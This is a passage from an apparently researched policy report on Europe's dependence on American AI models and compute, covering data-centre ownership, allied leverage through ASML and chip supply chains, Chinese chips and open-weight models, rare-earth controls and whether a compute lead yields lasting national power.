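Even a small amount of European-owned computing capacity could be valuable if it kept essential services running in a crisis. An American order would affect a German hospital differently depending on whether an American or a German company owned the data centre it used, even if the Nvidia chips were the same.

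| What Washington might do | Hospital using an American-owned data centre | Hospital using a German-owned data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Order American cloud companies to stop serving it | Service stops, possibly the same day | Service continues |
| Order an American developer to withdraw a closed model | Model is lost | Model is lost |
| Demand the hospital's data | The parent company may have to comply | Much harder, unless the operator has business in the United States |
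| Refuse to license new chips for German buyers | Little effect if American owners are exempt | Service continues, but the machines age without replacement |
| Stop Nvidia's repairs and software updates for German buyers | Little effect if American owners are exempt | Service continues at first, with growing faults and security gaps |

German ownership does not remove every foreign claim on data, because a European company can face legal demands wherever it does business. ICLE cites OVH, a French cloud company that faced legal process in Canada.

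Ownership protects a country from a sudden shutdown but gives it a weaker claim on new chips. If Washington ever added Germany to the five countries on the November rule's list, a German operator would have to wait for a licence, while Amazon's site in Frankfurt, exempt as an American buyer, would keep receiving chips.

Owning their own computing is often worthwhile for allies, since installed chips keep working for years even as they fall behind newer ones. But a programme to build European data centres is most vulnerable while it is under way, because it needs large deliveries from Nvidia every year until the sites are full. The EU's parallel plan for more European chips would bring results only in the 2030s, according to ICLE.

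ICLE's strongest point is that no rule about ownership or staff would have kept Fable 5 available in Europe in June, because Washington's order applied to the model, not the cloud. Supporters of ownership can reply that a hospital with secure machines could have switched to an open-weight model, and that Washington could not have taken those machines away. But the American cloud's customers could also have switched, since the order did not affect their accounts. Ownership would matter if, in a broader dispute, Washington also ordered the cloud companies to close accounts. Europe would then need a good model ready to run, and many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, which raises other concerns.

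### Higher costs and weaker models

Critics say that public bodies would pay more for worse technology. According to RUSI, they warn that governments with tight budgets may refuse to pay a premium and that companies sheltered from global competition may become less competitive. RUSI also reports that European providers say their prices match American ones for comparable services.

The overall premium need not be large. If Levels 3 and 4 covered 10% of a government's cloud spending and those services cost 30% more, its total cloud bill would rise by 3%. The increase would be much larger if governments put most of their work in the top levels, as ICLE fears. Moving existing systems would cost extra in either case.

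A more serious objection is that allies could lose the use of the best models. ICLE argues that second-best AI may be inadequate for defence and intelligence, the fields in which governments are most likely to demand European control. Buying it to increase security could have the opposite effect if, for example, a cyber defence team without the strongest model missed flaws that an attacker with a better one found.

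The usual reply, as RUSI puts it, is that an inferior or absent capability may be better than an untrustworthy one. That is convincing for systems that must never stop, such as hospital records or military communications, where a modest model that always works is more useful than a better one that might become unavailable. It is less convincing for finding software flaws, because a team that uses the best American model for eleven months and loses it for one still finds more flaws than a team that never had it.

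So governments do better to keep essential systems on European machines and rent American models for work that can survive an interruption. The act allows this through its levels and its exception for services with no adequate alternative. The exception weakens the critics' objection, because a public body could still buy an American frontier model if nothing else met its needs, but it also means the act would do least to reduce dependence on the models themselves.

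### Whether buyers are switching

Some governments have begun to move away from foreign digital suppliers. According to Desmarais, Austria's armed forces took 16,000 workstations off Microsoft Office in 2025. The country's defence ministry has turned to Nextcloud and LibreOffice, open-source programs for file storage and office work. The Dutch defence ministry has hired the telecoms company KPN and the French contractor Thales to build a cloud without American providers. RUSI reports that Germany and Denmark have also moved away from foreign suppliers.

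Others have stayed with American suppliers, including some of the strongest advocates of sovereignty. France's domestic intelligence agency extended its partnership with Palantir, an American data analysis company, in December 2025, while the French government was promoting European alternatives.

European providers' share of the market is flat. Their sales are rising about as fast as everyone else's, but they are not winning customers from American companies overall. The Commission's figures came out in June, too early to reflect any reaction to the order against Anthropic.

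The clearest cases of switching also involve products that are easy to replace. Austria could replace its word processors because free alternatives already did much the same job, but a ministry that wants to replace a frontier American AI model has no European equivalent. Office software and file storage are still worth moving, since losing them would stop a ministry's daily work, but Austria's experience is little guide to how quickly Europe could do without American AI.

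## The case for making the United States depend on its allies

Europe has no replacement for frontier American models, but American AI companies also depend on allies for things they cannot replace. Since late 2025, several writers have argued that allies should increase this dependence. Allies would keep using American AI but supply so much of what it needs that cutting them off would hurt the United States too. The proposals are aimed at middle powers, meaning states other than the United States and China that have real economic or diplomatic weight.

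### What the proposals would trade

Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment in Washington, has written more about this strategy than anyone else. *Forging a Pax Silica* describes an alliance in which the United States increasingly dominates the most strategic industries while its partners weaken. He thinks this arrangement was bound to end whoever was president. *Import Imperatives* warns middle powers against assuming that someone will always sell them frontier AI, and against spending their money trying to build it themselves. He wants them to strengthen their negotiating position and then import it.

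Leicht's *A roadmap for AI middle powers* argues that ordinary trade would not give allies enough protection. It accepts that commercial incentives are sufficient while AI remains mostly civilian, because a supplier loses money by refusing to sell. But if governments come to treat the best models as weapons, state-run projects may withhold them from allies despite the lost revenue.

Leicht's essay "Alliance Engine" proposes a partnership in which American developers supply the models and allied manufacturers in Europe supply production data, engineering knowledge and a share of the market for industrial AI. According to *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026), by Cristina Caffarra of EuroStack, a fierce critic of the essay, Leicht wants governments to subsidise joint ventures between the developers and manufacturers and loosen the rules on industrial data. He expects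 the partners to become so dependent on each other that neither could squeeze the other out. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast on AI, he called the aim "minimal mutual dependency".

Europe 2031, a scenario by eight writers about the continent's decline, presents a bleaker version. Its *Summary* (2026) is dated 11 June, the day before the order against Anthropic. In the scenario, Washington starts rationing frontier AI by country in 2029, and American cloud companies halve most of Europe's allocation. The *Summary* proposes bringing tens of gigawatts of computing to Europe, partly with American companies. Europe would offer special zones, energy and fast permits, and would ask for guaranteed access to frontier models and European jurisdiction over the sites. The Netherlands, Germany and France would also form a small coalition with countries such as Japan,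 South Korea, Canada and Britain, and bargain jointly. The writers are warier than Leicht about factories, since they would open industrial data to domestic developers and screen foreign purchases of manufacturers.

*A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026) also puts guaranteed access first. It considers building a European frontier model, but concentrates on access to foreign ones because a successful European project would cost so much. Chatham House recommends a narrower exchange, in which a country invests in one or two specialist niches, blocks foreign takeovers of companies in them, and trades its expertise for long-term access to models or compute.

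Some Americans make a similar case. *Why the United States Needs Europe* (Bosticco, 2026) argues that Europe is both a huge market for American technology and a coproducer of it, so Washington should offer allies a stake in that technology instead of exploiting their dependence.

### Sites, power and permits

Speed is the most useful thing a host country can offer. Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculate that an American data centre would lose more money from a one-year delay than from a doubling of its electricity price. Losing typical state tax incentives would cost it only about 60% as much as the delay. Servers make up most of a data centre's cost and are priced about the same everywhere, so cheap land or labour makes little difference. Europe would have to speed up its permits and grid connections before it had much to offer.

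Europe 2031 also expects hosting compute to deter a cutoff. Its *Compute Forecast* says anyone would "think twice" about restricting a continent with half the world's compute. That may be true, but Europe has only about 5%. Even ten gigawatts would cost $500–600 billion at the price Jensen Huang gave investors, which explains why Europe 2031 wants American companies to help build it.

American ownership would weaken the deterrent, however, because the owner could close European accounts remotely. The host could seize the site in return, and the threat of losing equipment worth tens of billions of dollars might restrain the company, though not necessarily the White House. According to Caffarra, even Leicht now concedes that hosting foreign data centres is "not a geopolitical strategy". Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that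 adversaries may take a growing interest in such sites, which might also expose hosts to military risk. The Parliament Magazine's *Europe’s doomsday AI scenario comes alive* reported that European researchers at a conference in June dismissed the idea of American-owned sites as contrary to Europe's real sources of leverage.

### Positions in the chip supply chain

Allies have much more to bargain with in the making of chips.

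| Ally | What its companies supply | Main obstacle to using it against Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | ASML's extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which no other company makes | The machines need American parts, and most go to Taiwan and South Korea |
| Germany | Zeiss's mirrors and Trumpf's lasers for those machines | Withholding them would stop ASML, a European company |
| Japan | Most photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used to print chips, and many of the silicon wafers | Japan relies on American forces for its defence |
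| South Korea | Most high-bandwidth memory | It also relies on American forces, and the American company Micron makes this memory too |
| Taiwan | Most of the world's advanced chips | It needs American weapons and support against China |

Cutting off memory or finished chips would hurt Nvidia fastest, because its production needs a steady supply of both. But South Korea and Taiwan could hardly risk American protection to get better terms for AI models. The Netherlands also depends on the United States for defence, through NATO, but its neighbours could give it more economic and military support than Taiwan's could.

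Some governments may not know which parts of the supply chain they hold. Liu and Turobov compared 117 policy documents with countries' actual positions in the chain and found that policies tend to mention visible products such as language models and leave out the materials, packaging and networking equipment behind them.

Pooling these positions might make each ally's threat more credible. In *The Future's Not Set*, the pseudonymous blogger guywj recommends trying this before allies commit to a joint frontier model costing some $500 billion. If the coalition collapsed, its members would at least have practised cooperating at little expense. Leicht argues in *The Moonshot* that any such coalition would depend on every member's contribution, so one departure could destabilise the rest.

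### What withholding ASML's machines would do

ASML is the hardest of these companies to replace, and the American AI boom has greatly increased its value. Its shares rose 60% in 2026, valuing it at close to $700 billion, according to Euronext's *Could AI chip boom make ASML Europe's first trillion-dollar firm*. One obstacle to further growth, according to the same article, is doubt about how long Google, Amazon and other hyperscalers will keep spending. A Dutch embargo would therefore hurt the customers whose spending supports the Netherlands' most valuable company.

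The Dutch government would also have to choose whom to refuse. It could stop deliveries to factories in the United States, such as Intel's and TSMC's in Arizona. That would set back Washington's plans to make more chips at home, but Nvidia would still get its processors from Taiwan. To slow American AI seriously, the Dutch would have to refuse TSMC and the Korean memory makers. Taiwan and South Korea would then bear the first losses, and South Korea is one of the partners that Europe 2031 proposes for the coalition. European carmakers and phone buyers would also face shortages.

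Even a complete refusal would take effect slowly. The world's stock of AI compute now doubles every nine months. If a refusal froze chip production at today's rate from the first day, the stock would still almost double within a year, and would be about a quarter smaller than otherwise. It would take two years for the stock to be less than half as large as it would have been without the refusal. The real effect would probably be slower, since chipmakers still have machines to install and could move some capacity from phone chips to AI chips.

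| Who acts | What it withholds | When the other side feels it |
|---|---|---|
| Washington | An online model | Within hours |
| Washington | Cloud accounts | The same day |
| The Hague | Parts and servicing for lithography machines | Probably weeks to months, as machines fail |
| The Hague | New lithography machines | A year or more |

A remote shutdown would be much faster. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML had told Dutch officials it could remotely disable its machines in Taiwan if China invaded. But disabling a friendly customer's machines would wreck a large part of the world's chip supply and persuade every chipmaker to look for another supplier, so it is hard to believe a threat to do this in response to losing access to an AI model.

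The delay matters more if AI is advancing quickly. On the podcast High Variance, Leicht discussed why middle powers may have only a few years to act. A government that lost access during such a period would suffer for many months before its own embargo did much damage. The threat of an embargo could still deter Washington from cutting off access permanently, because American companies plan their chip supply years ahead, but it would do little to shorten an 18-day outage.

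### American parts and European votes

ASML owns Cymer, a San Diego company that builds much of the light source for its extreme ultraviolet machines. The US government could block Cymer's exports despite its Dutch ownership, but it would gain little by answering a Dutch embargo this way. ASML could not finish new machines for anyone without the light source, so blocking exports would make the shortage worse. Washington would more likely retaliate with tariffs, sanctions or restrictions on cloud services.

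Europe can refuse to sell to the United States, but American parts make it harder to sell to China instead. *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, suggests that middle powers have little reason to keep sending AI chips to the United States if it denies them its best models and China does not. It says they should be willing to change sides. ASML, at least, could barely do this, because Washington can block sales of any machine that contains controlled American parts.

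The Dutch government licenses ASML's exports and could legally act alone, but it would then face American retaliation alone unless its neighbours promised to share the burden. In the Europe 2031 story, other member states offer little help when Washington presses the Dutch to stop selling older machines to China, and the Dutch give in. The EU later tries to use its law against economic coercion, known as the "trade bazooka", but too few governments vote in favour.

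The failed vote is fictional but plausible. Under the real law, at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing 65% of the EU's population, must first agree that a foreign government is using trade measures to force a policy change. The June order would have been hard to describe that way, because Washington demanded nothing from Europe. Poland and the Baltic states, which rely on American troops to deter Russia, would have particular reason to hesitate. In the spring, member states could not agree quickly even on joining Pax Silica.

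*Europe 2031 a response and call for open ended inquiry*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the scenario concedes too much by presenting ASML as something for Washington to seize rather than as Europe's strongest source of leverage. The objection is fair, since Washington could not easily run the company without its Dutch engineers and German suppliers. But that would not make it easy for Europe to use ASML as a threat.

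### Caffarra's objection

Caffarra argues in *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI* (2026) that deep integration with American AI would destroy whatever leverage Europe has. She rejects three assumptions that she attributes to supporters of integration: that America and Europe would simply be trading what each does best, that leverage would win Europe a fair share of the profits, and that a contract could secure the terms.

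Caffarra reasons that profits go to the side with more bargaining power, which depends on what each side could fall back on if the deal ended. Suppose a machine-tool maker in Stuttgart pays €5 million a year for an AI model that saves it €20 million. Before signing, it can take a rival's offer. Five years later, the model schedules its production, and switching suppliers would stop the factory for a month. The supplier can then raise its price and take much of the saving. Caffarra thinks a contract would not prevent this, because circumstances change and long-term contracts are "almost never enforceable".

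The factory would also give away the knowledge that made it valuable. She writes that an embedded model would have to take in the company's processes, trade secrets, customer contracts, prices and correspondence to be useful. A hyperscaler would process this information on its own machines, and she sees no reason to trust promises that it would stay in Europe. If the American partner learned enough from it, the German company would lose its bargaining power as well as its secrets.

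Caffarra says Europe has made this mistake before. European businesses built on American search engines, app stores and online marketplaces, expecting fair treatment because the platforms needed them. But there were two app stores and two million apps, so no single app maker mattered much. She fears the same imbalance in industry and calls the proposed bargain "more dependency, moved down a level from the cloud into the factory". She wants Europe to build its own stack. She also questions who funds the proposals, though *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* states that it received no funding from any company, government or EU institution.

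### How far the objection holds

Caffarra's warning applies best to industrial data. Once an American developer has learned how a factory works, it keeps that knowledge, and it can also learn from factories in Japan or South Korea. Leicht expects both partners to be locked in, but a developer with fifty industrial partners can lose one much more easily than a factory can lose the model that runs it.

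A lithography machine is different because using it does not teach the customer how to make one. TSMC has worked closely with ASML for decades and still needs ASML to service its machines and supply the next one. ASML's valuation is good evidence that a company can integrate deeply with American suppliers and customers and still keep a large share of the profits. It also contradicts the broadest form of Caffarra's claim, that integration leaves a supplier without bargaining power.

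ASML's relationship with Zeiss is close to what Leicht hopes for. Zeiss is the only supplier of ASML's most advanced mirrors, and ASML is their only buyer. ASML reinforced the partnership in 2016 by agreeing to buy 24.9% of Zeiss's semiconductor business. Commitments can therefore last when both sides would lose badly by leaving. However, both companies are in the EU, and neither company's government is trying to cut off the other.

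ASML's profits have not brought the Dutch government comparable freedom to act. The government restricted exports to China in 2023 after American pressure, and Washington is still pressing for more restrictions. Leicht's strategy works only if an asset that makes money for its owner also gives the owner's government political influence, and the Dutch experience so far is evidence against this.

Factories could also integrate with American AI less deeply than Caffarra fears. DW's *Germany bets on industrial AI to rival US and China* (2026) reported that Deutsche Telekom opened an Industrial AI Cloud in Munich in February to reduce Germany's reliance on American computing providers. A manufacturer could keep its records there, run an open-weight model for routine work and rent an American model for harder problems. Caffarra herself points out that open-weight models have narrowed the gap with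 the most advanced models. In *Europe 2031 is a bet not a forecast*, Frederike Kaltheuner notes that the scenario rules out this option by having Washington and Beijing ban open models.

Companies may not choose the cautious arrangement on their own, because each gains from the deepest integration with the best model, while the whole country loses bargaining power. Governments that want leverage from industrial AI would therefore have reason to subsidise only projects that can switch AI models, and to keep production data under the manufacturer's control. Leicht's subsidies, as Caffarra describes them, would encourage the opposite by rewarding exclusive partnerships.

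Caffarra's point about contracts is too broad for dealings between companies, but the June order supports it where a government can intervene. Her remedy also has a weakness, because Europe would have to protect its supply of American chips while it built its own stack. Its position in lithography is one of the few things it could bargain with.

Allied chokepoints did not prevent the June cutoff. The Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan lost access to the models with everyone else, and Roberto Viola could not get a guarantee of access even though the EU is home to ASML. This is weaker evidence against the strategy than it looks, because no government threatened to withhold anything and the outage was short. But it does expose a gap in the strategy, because dependence can restrain Washington only if the official making the decision considers how allies might respond. The State Department, which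 would have been most likely to raise the subject, had no formal part in the June decision.

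## China's answer: its own chips, open models and a rival coalition

China faces the allies' problem in a harsher form, because Washington withholds the best US chips from Chinese companies and Beijing cannot expect an exemption. Chinese officials call this containment and have responded by pursuing self-reliance. They offer other countries open-weight models and a new international organisation based in Shanghai.

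### Beijing's case

*DeepSeek开源昇腾平台生产级推理代码DeepInfer 已承接V4.1 Flash流量* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, dates the drive for self-reliance to May 2019, when Washington put Huawei on the Entity List. Many Chinese companies then saw for the first time that a chip or an operating system could suddenly become an insurmountable barrier. The writer asks how far a company can grow while others control its core technology. Mark Carney made much the same argument in June about countries with one supplier. President Xi Jinping told the Politburo in April 2025 that China should become self-reliant in AI, including advanced chips and basic software.

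Xi made the case to an international audience at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, less than three weeks after Washington lifted its order against Anthropic's models. In his speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), he called for openness and opposed rule by "one country" in AI (SCMP, *Xi Jinping calls for ‘openness’, opposes ‘one country’ rule in AI*, 2026). He also wanted more help for developing countries, to avoid a "new historical injustice" (Henan government, *Xi calls for equitable AI governance*, 2026). Another official at the conference promised that China would provide high-performance open-source models to the world (Shanghai government, *AI integration, wider use will empower industries*, 2026).

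The June order made this speech easy to give, but Beijing's own record is less open. In July, *AI's new gatekeepers* (Li, 2026) reported that both China and the United States were tightening control over frontier models. Beijing has also restricted its own exports to win political disputes.

### How far Chinese chips have come

Huawei's best AI chip, the Ascend 950, does arithmetic about half as fast as Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips, nearly twice as many as in 2025, and Nvidia will make 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much faster, so its output would equal about 23 million H100s, compared with 880,000 for Huawei. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) puts the difference at roughly 25 times.

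Huawei's main difficulty is high-bandwidth memory. Half of its chips this year probably use a slower kind that Chinese factories can already make in quantity. Another 430,000 depend on smuggled memory or on Samsung memory that Huawei stockpiled before the controls tightened, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. It projects that by 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable memory as Chinese factories can give Huawei, and will get nine times as much computing from each gigabyte. Together these make a gap of about 99 times, so Huawei's output could stay near 1% of Nvidia's if it uses only Chinese memory.

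Huawei does better at running finished models than these figures suggest. It links 384 chips into one system, compared with 72 in an Nvidia rack. At the prices Epoch AI assumes, its chips also move about as much data per dollar as Nvidia's, and data movement often limits how fast a model writes its answer. But Nvidia's software is more mature, so its customers get more out of each chip.

Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI data centres in China. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images of the cooling equipment to estimate how much power its buildings can handle, and Huawei's sales to work out which chips were probably inside. They estimated that the site has the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus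 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Of the other Chinese sites they examined, only two were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

Colossus 2 is pulling further ahead of Horinger. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* put the American site at 1.475 million H100-equivalents by 27 November, which leaves Horinger with about 5.5% as much computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the Chinese site will have 141,000 in early 2028, still less than a tenth of what Colossus 2 has now.

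Horinger is weak evidence of self-reliance. It runs mostly on Huawei's previous chip, the Ascend 910C, and Epoch AI cites a teardown of one 910C in which engineers found South Korean memory and processors made by TSMC. Much of the site's capacity may therefore come from foreign parts that Huawei can no longer buy legally. A building due to open in early 2028 will be a better test, because Huawei plans to fill it with the Ascend 950.

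DeepSeek already uses that chip commercially. On 1 December it published the software that runs one of its models, V4.1 Flash, on the Ascend 950, and said the system was handling substantial live traffic. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026), users in a two-hour sample typically waited 277 milliseconds for an answer to begin, although the average request contained about 98,000 tokens (word fragments). These are DeepSeek's own figures, and they make the chips look faster than they are, because the system had kept most of the input from earlier requests and did not have to process it again. The figures also cover only the running of a finished model, and training a new one on Huawei's chips would be harder.

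Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2028, or even 2027. They write that DeepSeek cannot buy all the compute it needs, while Huawei has no frontier laboratory to show what its chips can do. Both sides of the American debate about chip sales can cite this case. The shortage supports Jensen Huang's claim that controls push Chinese developers towards Huawei. But Shan and Patel also describe pressure inside China to build a fully domestic system, which might have moved DeepSeek to Huawei even if Nvidia had been free to sell.

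Few of these chips are available to other countries. In September Huawei shelved its global rollout because demand in China exceeded supply, according to Shilov's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (2026). TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026) reports that Huawei instead began renting the chips to foreign customers through its cloud on 30 November. Huawei and several partners have also opened a cluster for foreign users in a southern Chinese city, at a cost of about $150 million, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026). At the $20,000 per chip that Epoch AI assumes, that would buy at most 7,500 chips, or fewer than 4,000 H100-equivalents. The cluster's users depend on machines under Chinese law, so a European ministry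 that left Amazon for it would still risk being cut off by a foreign power.

### Open-weight models as a fallback

Chinese models are more useful to American allies than Chinese chips are. Once a ministry in Berlin has downloaded an open-weight model, neither Beijing nor Washington can take it back, so the ministry has something to fall back on if its American supplier cuts it off. Reiners thinks Europeans may find Chinese open models irresistible because they cost much less to run than American ones.

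The ministry would still need chips. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even compressed to four bits each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, so one copy needs about ten Nvidia H200 chips to hold it and more to run it. A government can afford that for a few hundred officials, but a national health service would need many such groups of chips. The chips would also have to be in place before the cutoff, in machines that the American supplier could not switch off.

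The ministry also cannot count on getting the next version. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* explains that Moonshot published K3's parameters under its own licence. Moonshot could keep its next model closed for commercial reasons or because Beijing told it to. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that open-weight models are more capable and "more politically exposed" than people commonly assume.

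The best measure of how good this fallback was in the summer of 2026 is a joint test by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It covered the ability to carry out cyberattacks, which was why Washington had withdrawn Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested whether models could exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. It also tested them on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

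| Test | Kimi K3 | Most capable American models |
|---|---|---|
| Browser flaws exploited to run any code the attacker chose | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress through the network attack | Step 17 of 32 | Step 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete network attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 and 7 for the two best |

K3 was therefore well behind, but it was better than GLM-5.2, another Chinese model and the most capable open-weight one for cyber work in June. K3 scored 32% on the browser test against 24% for GLM-5.2, which on average reached only step 11 of the network attack. Moonshot released K3 more than two weeks after the American order ended, so a security team that lost Mythos 5 in June would have had to make do with GLM-5.2.

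UK AISI and CAISI call the results preliminary. K3's overall cyber score rests on the browser test alone, which makes it less certain than the other models' scores. The simulated network had no defenders and contained a deliberate way in. The evaluators also switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would get less help from those models than the evaluators did. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, so for a legitimate security team the gap between K3 and the American models may be narrower in practice than in the tests.

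The test is little evidence of how well models summarise medical notes or draft letters, and a weaker model may be good enough for those tasks. But it is evidence against Reiners's description of Chinese open models as comparable in performance to American ones, at least for the hardest security work. However, Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that a separate AISI analysis found open-weight models closer to closed ones on cyber tasks than they had been before 2026.

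Better open models also help attackers, who can download them too. K3's one complete attack shows that it can sometimes break into a small, poorly defended network by itself once someone gives it a way in. As such models spread, allied defenders have more reason to want the strongest models, which are still American, to find flaws in their own systems before attackers do.

### What China did with rare earths

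China has its own chokepoint, rare-earth refining, and has been more willing to use it than any American ally has been to use lithography or memory. In April 2025, two days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets containing them. Within about two months, carmakers or their suppliers in the United States, Europe and Japan had stopped some production lines. The licence requirement applied to exports to every country, so European factories lost supplies because of a dispute between Washington and Beijing.

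In October China announced a much wider rule. Foreign companies would need a Chinese licence to export certain goods if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the goods' value, even if the goods never passed through China. The rule closely resembled the American controls on foreign-made chips. Chinese officials would have reviewed exports of rare earths for the most advanced chips case by case. Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff. On 30 October he and Xi agreed to a truce. Beijing suspended its rule for a year, and Washington suspended a new rule that had extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by those already on it.

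China thus got an American export control suspended by threatening to withhold its own exports. No American ally has tried this over AI. China was better placed to do it than the Netherlands or South Korea because it does not rely on American forces for its defence and its embargo works quickly. A car factory may hold only a few weeks' supply of magnets.

China targeted Japan next. In January 2026, it banned exports of dual-use goods, which include some rare earths, to Japan's military and for any other use that would strengthen it. China was punishing an American ally for a political position, because Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi had said that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could justify a Japanese military response. The June order against Anthropic did not punish allies for their political positions.

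The pressure made Washington more cautious towards China and more interested in its allies. Rhodium Group expects Washington to stop short of the strictest chip controls, partly for fear of Chinese retaliation. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to become the largest shareholder in MP Materials, which owns the main American rare earth mine, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. Pax Silica, launched that December, covers minerals as well as chips. Reiners writes that Washington recognises it needs European support to break China's hold on critical minerals. That gives Europe something to bargain with, but it did not get the EU a guarantee of access to American models.

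### Whether allies are moving towards Beijing

On 16 July 2026, the day before Xi's speech, 29 countries signed an agreement to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Its stated purpose is to promote cooperation on AI and make it "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The organization is outside the United Nations system, though the UN secretary-general attended the signing. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries.

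Xi offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says 30 countries will be able to use a Chinese AI system that warns of dangerous weather. Both offers are modest and use few of the advanced chips that China is short of.

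They may still appeal to governments that expect little from Washington. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said at the conference that no country should remain merely a consumer of AI. Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, said he wanted a "multi-aligned" system, which suggests he hopes to work with both powers. Two of the founders, Indonesia and Brazil, are among the five countries for which Washington began requiring chip licences in November. Both had joined four months earlier, so the licences cannot explain why they signed, but the new requirement gives them another reason to keep a Chinese option. Thailand, an American treaty ally whose prime minister spoke at the conference, is also among the five.

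America's closest allies have not joined China's coalition. Stanciuc reported that Kazakhstan was the only country in both coalitions when the State Department drafted its August letter telling partners to choose. The EU has grown more suspicious of China in recent years and now classifies it as a "systemic rival". According to Reiners, French and German leaders want a new trade tool that could close entire markets to Chinese goods. Canada reached a trade deal with Beijing in January 2026, but it mainly concerned electric cars and farm products. Canada has looked to Europe for an alternative to the American AI stack.

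Companies and developers in allied countries are adopting Chinese AI faster than their governments are, because they can use an open Chinese model without joining China's coalition. Beijing has less power over these users than Washington has over users of a closed American model. A German manufacturer that runs Kimi K3 on its own machines depends on Moonshot only for new versions, and it still has to get its next chips from an American company.

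## Whether a lead in compute gives lasting national power

The United States, the European Union and China are all spending money and using up goodwill on compute because they expect it to matter greatly for national power. The strongest version of this view is that compute will become one of the main things world politics is organized around. States would rank one another by how much compute they can use, choose partners to get it, and trade other things for it, such as military bases or minerals. Many goods are valuable without having this effect. For example, every army needs steel, but countries don't choose their allies based on who will sell it to them.

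In *The Compute Hierarchy*, Ereli (2026) uses the British scholar Susan Strange's idea of structural power to argue that a lead in compute gives lasting national power. Strange defined structural power as the ability to set the conditions under which a state chooses, as distinct from the ability to force it to act. She found this power in security, production, finance and knowledge, and Ereli argues that all four increasingly depend on compute.

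The argument that a lead in compute gives lasting national power needs four claims to be true. More compute must produce more capable AI, and more capable AI must make a country richer or stronger in war. Someone must also be able to withhold compute, and the countries denied it must fail to find a substitute in time.

### What extra compute buys

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared the training compute and test scores of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It separated the effect of compute from general progress in methods, each developer's skill and the peculiarities of each model. At the frontier, compute explained 80–90% of performance. The best model at the end of the period used almost 5,000 times as much training compute as the best one at the start, while methods shared across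 the industry made training only 7.5 times more efficient.

But scores rise slowly with compute. In their data, ten times as much compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2. That would raise a model's score from 50% to about 69%, while doubling the compute would raise it only to about 56%. A country therefore needs several times its rival's compute to get clearly better models this way.

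The study ends before most reasoning models appeared. These models work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI found that on three of four measures they improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models, while the fourth measure showed no acceleration. Around the time they appeared, developers also began using more compute to run models and more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Compute probably still mattered a great deal, but the size of the initial training run became a poorer guide to what a model could do.

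A country must also keep increasing its compute to hold a lead. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the compute used for the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year. At that rate, a country that trained the world's largest model and then kept its training compute constant would be using a twenty-fifth of the leader's compute two years later.

### When AI speeds up AI research

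An early lead would be worth more if it helped its owner extend it. The best evidence on this comes from METR, a group that evaluates AI models, whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it.

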